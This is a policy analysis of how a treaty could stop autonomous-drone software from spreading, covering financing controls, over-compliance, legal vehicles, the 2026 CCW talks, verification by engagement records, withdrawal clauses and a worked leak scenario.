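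Less evidence is available on Resolution 1540. When it was adopted, Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) warned that the resolution's effect would depend on whether the monitoring committee and supporting states could get it implemented. States were supposed to report within six months, but a few, including North Korea, had still not done so by 2022. The committee mainly records which laws each country has, not how often they are enforced. Its mandate was originally two years but has been extended to November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

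Parties to a software treaty should report their investigations, charges, convictions and the sums they have frozen each year, as well as their statutes. If a country with a large electronics trade has opened no investigations after five years, proliferation or its financing is probably going uninvestigated there.

### Front companies and cryptocurrency

FATF (2025) groups the main methods of evasion under four headings: intermediaries, hidden ownership, cryptocurrency and other new technology, and shipping. The first three matter for software, but shipping hardly does, since software doesn't have to be moved by sea.

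A freezing order applies to the people and companies it names, so a sanctioned person can evade it by using a front company. In one French case, a business owner's wife became manager of one of his companies less than a month before the United States put him on its sanctions list. In another, two companies bought electronic components and sent them through a firm in a third country to a sanctioned Russian buyer. Reports from banks and an investigation by the French financial intelligence unit led to a freeze on the two companies' assets.

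These networks leave signs banks can look for. In a Canadian case involving controlled integrated circuits, some money arrived from a country other than the one in the sender's listed address. The company then emptied its account through cheques to shareholders and transfers to an online payment firm. These signs don't prove a crime, but they give investigators a reason to ask the supplier what the company bought. A public register of companies' real owners would help more than better screening software, if someone checks the entries.

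Cryptocurrency lets a buyer pay without using a bank, and it lets a weapons programme fund itself through theft. North Korea, for example, stole $1.5 billion from the exchange ByBit in February 2025. A programme funded this way needs no willing donor whom a prosecutor could charge with providing funds, so the model offence also covers people who "raise" or "move" funds.

Most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger, so investigators can follow stolen coins from address to address and wait for the thief to exchange them for ordinary money. Services that mix many users' coins make this harder. The treaty should therefore require exchanges as well as banks to check their customers. The UN cybercrime convention expressly includes "virtual assets" in its definition of property, and the new treaty should copy that wording.

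### Over-compliance and open-source developers

A bank risks a fine and bad publicity if it lets an illicit payment through, but usually loses only a small fee if it refuses an honest customer, so it has a reason to refuse too many. If the bank in the screening example blocked every flagged payment, it would stop 125 innocent payments for each illicit one. Some banks go further and close the accounts of whole groups of customers. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with their banks. Small robotics firms and foreign students who rent cloud computers could expect similar treatment under a software treaty.

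Drafters can reduce this pressure by protecting banks that made reasonable checks and by requiring them to give reasons when they close an account. They can also exempt low-risk activities. In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian payments from the asset freezes in its sanctions regimes. A similar exemption could cover payments by recognised universities for ordinary computing equipment. Supervisors should collect figures on refused payments, closed accounts and useful reports, because a rise in the first two without a rise in the third is a warning sign of over-compliance.

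Sanctions can also disrupt open-source development. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that North Korean hackers had used. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, removed the project and suspended its developers' accounts. A few weeks later the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the parts of Tornado Cash that run automatically and that nobody owns or can change. The government lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

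Courts have also convicted two of the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Both men had helped to build a working service that handled large sums, so their cases are a poor guide to how courts would treat a volunteer who fixes a bug in a public autopilot. Volunteers may still worry when they read that developers have gone to prison.

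Donors are even further from the harm. Someone who gives $50 to an autopilot project may have read that soldiers use it, but the money pays for servers and maintenance that benefit every user. Under the model offence, she is liable only if she intends to help someone build an unauthorised weapon. A "should have known" standard might make her liable without that intent, and a cautious payment company could stop processing donations to the project before any prosecutor investigated.

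The exemption for public projects will protect some bad projects. A group could publish a swarm controller, collect donations from sympathisers and describe itself as a robotics club. Prosecutors might still be able to prove intent from its private messages, choice of test targets and the identities of its largest donors. If they could not, the authorities could apply the publication rule to the software without prosecuting the donors.

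## Choosing the legal form and making states comply

Offences, licences and safeguards become binding only when governments put them into a legal form. The form determines which governments can block the rules, which must obey them and how quickly anyone can correct a mistake. There are five realistic options.

### Five vehicles compared

| Vehicle | Who can block it | Whom it binds | Speed of amendment | Instruments it suits |
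|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Any of the 128 parties | States that accept the protocol | Years | Limits on transferring finished weapons; some criminal offences |
| Treaty through the General Assembly or outside the UN | No single state, if the negotiators allow votes | States that ratify it | Years, unless an annex has a faster procedure | Criminal offences and transfer limits |
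| Security Council resolution | Any of the five permanent members | All UN members | Days or weeks, if the permanent members agree | Crimes and financing controls aimed at non-state groups |
| Export-control arrangement | Any member, where the group works by consensus | Companies, through each member's national law | About a year | Hardware limits and software sent to known recipients |
| US-China agreement open to others | Either of the two | The two and whoever joins | Weeks, if the two agree | For general-purpose AI, all four |

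The CCW is a framework with separate protocols. A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. Most of the rules concern the use of weapons in war, but some also cover transfers. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids parties to transfer them to anyone, and the 1996 protocol on mines restricts transfers and requires penal sanctions for certain violations. There is therefore precedent for including a transfer rule in a protocol on autonomous weapons, but a rule on what a programmer may publish in peacetime would fit poorly there. Because the CCW works by consensus, states can also block a proposal they consider too weak. In 2011 a US-backed protocol on cluster munitions failed after some fifty states objected that it would undercut the stricter treaty many of them had already joined.

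The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when consensus fails. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted the same text five days later. The weakness of this route is that states can stay out of the treaty. This is a serious problem for safeguards against copying, because a treaty without the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Turkey would mostly bind states that have little dangerous software to guard. It matters less for a ban, which may shame outsiders into changing their behaviour.

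A Security Council resolution binds all states, including those that had no say in it, and many governments resent this. The United States and Russia oppose binding limits on their own autonomous weapons and can veto any resolution. But both voted for Resolution 1540, and a resolution aimed only at armed groups and smugglers would place few limits on their own armed forces.

Supplier states can act without a treaty by adopting matching controls. In September 2024 the United States began waiving some licence requirements for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on items such as quantum computers and certain chip-making equipment. This approach rewards governments for taking part and avoids the veto that each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement holds, but participating governments can loosen their rules whenever a large sale is at stake.

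The MIRI draft relies on a US-China agreement because those two countries lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring in nearly every other country. A US-China agreement is much less suitable for drones, since many more countries can build them.

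For autonomous weapons, it seems best to divide the work. The Security Council could require states to criminalise supply to armed groups, supplier states could control hardware and software exports, and a CCW protocol could restrict sales of finished weapons. All three should use the same technical annex, because a company facing three definitions of the same software will choose the most convenient one.

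### The experts' text of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of work. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes what counts as such a weapon, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch also reports that Russia and the United States had parts of the text removed, including references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying the Washington Post, adds that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the report on the last day and deleted a requirement for people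 to review military targets that AI had identified.

Removing all references to design and development matters most for software controls, because a safeguard against copying has to apply in the laboratory, long before anyone uses the weapon.

The experts' draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a rule that states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, announced on 3 September that he had deleted a paragraph. Judging by Austria's description, it was almost certainly the one containing this rule. The chair said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while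 "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia said it would have liked the revised text to address the transfer and diversion of these weapons.

In den Bosch presented the adopted elements to another meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, he listed the description of the weapons, humanitarian law, human control, measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, and accountability. He did not mention transfer, proliferation or safeguards for software, and there is no sign that anyone restored the deleted paragraph.

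Even that paragraph would have been a poor nonproliferation rule, because humanitarian law mainly concerns how an army uses a weapon, not who has it, which is the concern of nonproliferation. The paragraph covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. A manufacturer could have sold any government a swarm that reliably tells tanks from buses, because such a swarm can be used lawfully.

Two other provisions of the December draft came closest to software controls. States were to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, but only to check that the weapon remained lawful. This review would cover many software updates. States were also to ensure that weapons could be deactivated in time or could destroy or disable themselves. A designer could use the same mechanism to erase the software of a lost drone, but the draft did not require this or mention copying.

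The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for more in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which warned that weapons designed to target people could spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists, and proposed a ban on developing and using them. But its proposed wording did not mention transfers either, so a drafter who wants nonproliferation rules in the CCW will have to write most of them from scratch.

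### The November mandate

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to start negotiations at once. Anews reports that the parties instead gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, "alongside other possible measures". In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

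Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries favoured a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had backed a call for negotiations.

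In September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with humanitarian law, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Austria had argued that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, which left its view on binding rules open. Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, went further than Russia in one respect, saying, according to another United Nations transcript, that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

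Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to Anews, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and its disappointment seems justified because the states that refused to negotiate can still block a protocol in 2028. Even if they relent, 20 states must accept the protocol, so binding rules before 2030 look unlikely.

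The phrase "other possible measures" is the most useful part of the mandate for drafting nonproliferation provisions. Armenia or another interested state could use it to propose an article on transfer and diversion, with the laser protocol as a precedent. If that fails, judging by the 163 votes, the General Assembly could start its own negotiations, but without most of the states whose software matters.

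### What states without the technology would gain

A government with no swarm software of its own can fairly ask why it should help others keep their lead. The standard answer is a bargain like the one in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by all parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

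In some respects this bargain has worked well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. About 190 states belong to the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined. But alliances, cost and the difficulty of making bomb material also held numbers down, and software has no equivalent to that difficulty.

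The promise of disarmament has worked badly. The nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, frustrated governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its parties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

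GovAI's idea of pairing nonproliferation with prohibition copies this arrangement. In its favour, a state can belong to both nuclear treaties, and the prohibition gives non-nuclear states a way to reject the idea that some countries are entitled to the bomb. But the prohibition has not removed any warheads. A government that has watched this for decades may not accept a separate prohibition treaty in return for joining a nonproliferation regime, because the states with the weapons would not have to sign it.

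A better version of the treaty would also include a partial ban that applies to every state. The obvious candidate is the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Nonproliferation rules would cover the weapons that remain legal, such as those that attack tanks and ships. States without the technology would at least get equal treatment on the most frightening category. But the United States and Russia would have to accept a limit on themselves, which they refused to do in Geneva.

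Members could also receive practical benefits. Trager would offer security guarantees, but Ukraine's experience makes it hard to persuade states to rely on them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Jammers, interceptors and counter-drone training would be more convincing, because members would already have them when a crisis began. They do little to spread attack software, although an attacker can learn from a jammer's design how to resist it.

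For general-purpose AI, Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions for those that still refuse to join. Hosted access is a good incentive because a hospital or ministry can use a model without receiving its weights. The provider can also cut off the service, so the treaty would have to stop it from doing so over an unrelated dispute. Otherwise, states that joined would have given up their own AI development for a benefit they could lose at any time.

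### Why inspectors cannot clear a program

States mostly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban includes a verification system. But those weapons offer little military advantage, while swarm software may offer a great deal.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider a treaty that bans autonomous attacks but allows remotely controlled ones in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They call it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expect states to regard the attempt as far too intrusive. A drone that already finds, tracks and ranks targets may need only a changed setting to attack them without approval. Even if inspectors examined every line of code, the army could install a different version the next day.

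They are more hopeful about detecting a whole programme, because an army that wants to rely on autonomous weapons has to test them extensively, and large trials are hard to hide. This argument was reasonable in 2013 but has weakened for small drones. Developers can now do much of the testing in simulation, and Russia and Ukraine can test at the front, where a test doesn't stand out from other drone attacks.

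### The engagement-record scheme

Since inspectors cannot clear the software in advance, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered a particular attack. Their scheme depends on a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the code no longer matches. With a common 256-bit hash, a forger would need around 10^77 attempts to find a different file with the same code.

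The scheme works as follows:

1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons with a treaty organisation. Inspectors check that each control console has a sealed recorder, called a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to examination. Each weapon can carry one too.
2. The operator and the responsible commander each have a code, perhaps stored on a physical key, without which the weapon will not work.
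3. The console records what the operator sees, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
4. When the operator orders an attack, the system saves the stretch of data up to and including that order. The state keeps this record.
5. The glass box stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. Together they form a "use of force identifier".
6. The console sends the identifier to the glass box on the weapon, which separately stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
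7. Inspectors periodically collect the identifiers. These reveal nothing about tactics, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash.
8. If there is good reason to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and recalculates the hash. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack. The order must also have come before the shot.

The design lets a state prove that it complied without opening its archives. Gubrud and Altmann present it as a first sketch, and it has gaps. A hash shows that a record has not changed, but not that it was accurate to begin with. A state could feed the console a staged video. It could also employ an operator who approves every target within half a second, though the recording would reveal this. A state might also claim to have lost a damaging record, so a treaty should treat a missing record as evidence against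 the state unless it can explain the loss.

The scheme is also much less suited to small drones than to large reusable ones. A one-way attack drone destroys its glass box when it explodes, so only the console's half of the evidence survives. If the enemy jams the radio link, which is when autonomy is most useful, the console cannot send an order or an identifier.

The scheme also cannot detect copying, count the copies or show who holds them. The glass box records attacks, and a thief who copies the software does not attack anyone. The copy may later run on an unregistered drone that has no box.

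The box on the weapon could also store a hash of the installed software at every take-off, which would reveal whether a registered drone had flown with an undeclared update. Investigators could compare that hash with the hash of software from a captured foreign drone. A match would prove copying, but a thief could prevent a match by changing a single character of the program.

The scheme is meant to verify a ban on autonomous attacks, but a pure nonproliferation regime would not include one. The states allowed to keep the weapons could attack without human approval, so they would have nothing to prove with the scheme's records. A drafter needs the scheme only if the treaty also restricts use, as the combined treaty suggested above would.

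### People, places and intelligence

The MIRI draft relies on evidence about what people and organisations are doing, gathered from interviews with researchers, insiders' reports of violations, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Under the draft, the United States and China also use their own intelligence services, because neither would trust an international body alone. Scher and colleagues add chip supply chain records, open sources and electricity consumption data, which help locate large computing sites.

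Some of these methods can detect copying. An engineer may know that a colleague took the code to a new employer. An inspector who searches a server can find an unregistered copy. Intelligence services can notice during a foreign army's exercises that its drones have suddenly started behaving like another country's.

Each method also has a predictable weakness. Researchers give rehearsed answers in interviews when their government is listening. Whistleblowers come forward mainly in countries where they don't expect to go to prison, so inspectors will hear mostly about violations in open societies unless whistleblowers elsewhere have protection. The treaty should offer them a secure channel outside their own government and, if necessary, asylum. Intelligence agencies often refuse to reveal how they know something, and after the false reports about Iraqi weapons in 2003, other governments have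 good reason to doubt unsupported claims.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to demand a short-notice inspection, but no party ever has, even though several have accused others of violations. Governments seem to fear finding nothing or facing retaliation in kind. A treaty on software should therefore include random inspections that need no accusation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft's inspectors may leak sensitive information. This is a serious objection to inspections under a treaty against copying, because every inspector who sees restricted code could leak it. Inspectors should work on the holder's premises with the holder's machines and take away only their conclusions.

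### Responding to a breach

A government breaches the treaty if it has no relevant law, ignores a known violator, hides a loss or supplies the software itself. A leak alone is not a breach, because the duty is to hinder copying and report losses.

Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend their own obligations. This is a bad remedy for nonproliferation, because it would allow more dangerous software to spread. The treaty should specify other penalties instead. The parties could ask the government concerned for an explanation and a plan to correct the problem, then cut off its software updates, hosted services and chip licences. These measures would affect a state that depends on foreign suppliers, but they would have little effect on the United States or China.

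Finke assumes that neither of those powers could switch off the other's AI infrastructure. He argues that their main reason to comply would then be the damage a violation would do to their reputation. He adds that reputation matters more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with the others, which is uncertain. Some researchers have proposed hardware that would let each signatory halt AI development by withholding a cryptographic key. That would give the parties a far stronger sanction, but each government would have to trust its rival not to withhold the key over an ordinary political dispute.

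The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and visa bans, and ultimately for disrupting the development of superintelligence where necessary. The threat of disruption might deter a small state, but it could start the kind of war that a treaty is supposed to prevent if the target is a nuclear power. Drafters should therefore specify who may authorise disruption and on what evidence.

The parties also need a policy on states outside the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from supplying certain chemicals to non-parties, which protects the rules and gives outsiders a reason to join. A software treaty could do the same with restricted modules, updates and advanced chips. This works only while the members control most of the supply, which for ordinary drone parts means China has to be a member.

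### Emergency amendments

A treaty can be slow to update even if it has a fast procedure for changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties change its lists of chemicals without a full amendment. In March 2018, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. The parties agreed to add this family of agents in November 2019. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, and a drone program could have gone through several generations in that time.

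A treaty on software should therefore let its technical committee list an item provisionally within, say, 72 hours. The entry would lapse after 90 days unless the parties confirmed it by a two-thirds vote. Any state could refuse to apply a provisional entry, but it would have to announce its refusal publicly so that the others could stop sending it the software. A CCW protocol is unlikely to contain such a procedure, because its parties would have to agree by consensus to give up their veto.

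### How states leave

A state may be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Finke points out that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or if the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, and he thinks the most likely such change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories in AI. Including a withdrawal clause is safer because the parties can then control its terms.

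Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that caps training compute. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In the meantime, a party could leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to resume training by the time the outsider was ready. The period would be shorter than usual, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites.

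His scenario is plausible. Something similar happened in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which had never joined. But four months is too short if the parties can monitor chips, since they would see the outsider's purchases well before construction began. Finke accepts that monitoring would change the calculation. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. The naval treaty is weak support, because Japan gave notice at the first opportunity and the treaty ended.

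As Finke also recognises, companies that expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse can spend its final year preparing, and lobbyists know exactly when to press governments. An agreement that continues unless a majority votes to end it would avoid some of these problems, although fewer states might sign it.

For restricted software, the main danger is different. A state can join, receive software under licence, give notice and keep everything. North Korea developed its nuclear programme while it belonged to the NPT, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The other parties still disagree about whether its withdrawal was valid. A clause for a software treaty could read:

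> A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, stating its reasons. Withdrawal does not end its duties concerning software, hardware or information it received under this treaty. If the party is engaged in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

The last sentence follows the nuclear prohibition treaty, which also requires twelve months' notice. That sentence will put off governments that expect a war, and a drafter may have to drop it to win their signatures. The second sentence is more important because it would give other states a legal basis for penalties if a former member sold its copies, even though they cannot force that member to delete them.

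### One leak from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at an arms contractor in country A copies the drone module described earlier, which recognises targets, divides them among aircraft and attacks without human approval. He sells the copy to a broker in country B, who passes it to an armed group in country C. All three countries are parties to the treaty.

**Detection.** Copying the module takes less than a minute. The contractor's system logs it, but nobody reads the log. Nine months later, soldiers in C shoot down three drones that kept attacking together after jammers had cut their radio links. Detection stops here if the explosions destroyed the processors, if C's army keeps the wreckage secret to study it, or if the army assumes the drones were following a programmed route. A standing offer of free laboratory analysis would give C a reason to share what it found.

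**Attribution.** C's technicians extract the target recogniser from one of the drones. To establish where it came from, investigators have to compare it with the original, which A will not hand over. A neutral laboratory could run both programs on the same few thousand images inside A's own facility and check whether they make the same odd mistakes. If A had marked each holder's copy, the laboratory could also identify the contractor. The inquiry stalls if A refuses the test, or if the armed group has retrained the recogniser so heavily that the result is unclear. Even with a perfect match, investigators need the access log to identify the engineer, and the contractor may have deleted it after six months.

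**Notification.** A now has to inform the other parties. Its defence ministry may object that a warning would reveal what the module can do, and its lawyers may argue that the deadline starts only once the theft is certain. The treaty can prevent some of this delay by starting the deadline at reasonable suspicion and requiring two notices. The first, due within 72 hours, would give the type of software, the approximate date of the theft and the suspected recipients. The second would give technical details later, and only to countries facing an attack. Prompt reporting should also count in A's favour.

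**Sanction.** State A can prosecute the engineer. The broker is harder to prosecute because State B never passed the required legislation and refuses to extradite him. This puts B in breach, and the other parties propose to suspend its chip licences and software updates. If the treaty body works by consensus, B can block the suspension. If the matter goes to the Security Council, one friendly permanent member can veto action against B. The treaty should exclude the accused state from the vote and let the others decide by a two-thirds majority.

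None of these penalties affects the armed group, which keeps the module. The parties can still freeze its suppliers' money and watch for bulk orders of flight controllers. A can also tell C's army which shapes and colours the recogniser tends to misread, so that soldiers can repaint their vehicles before the next attack.
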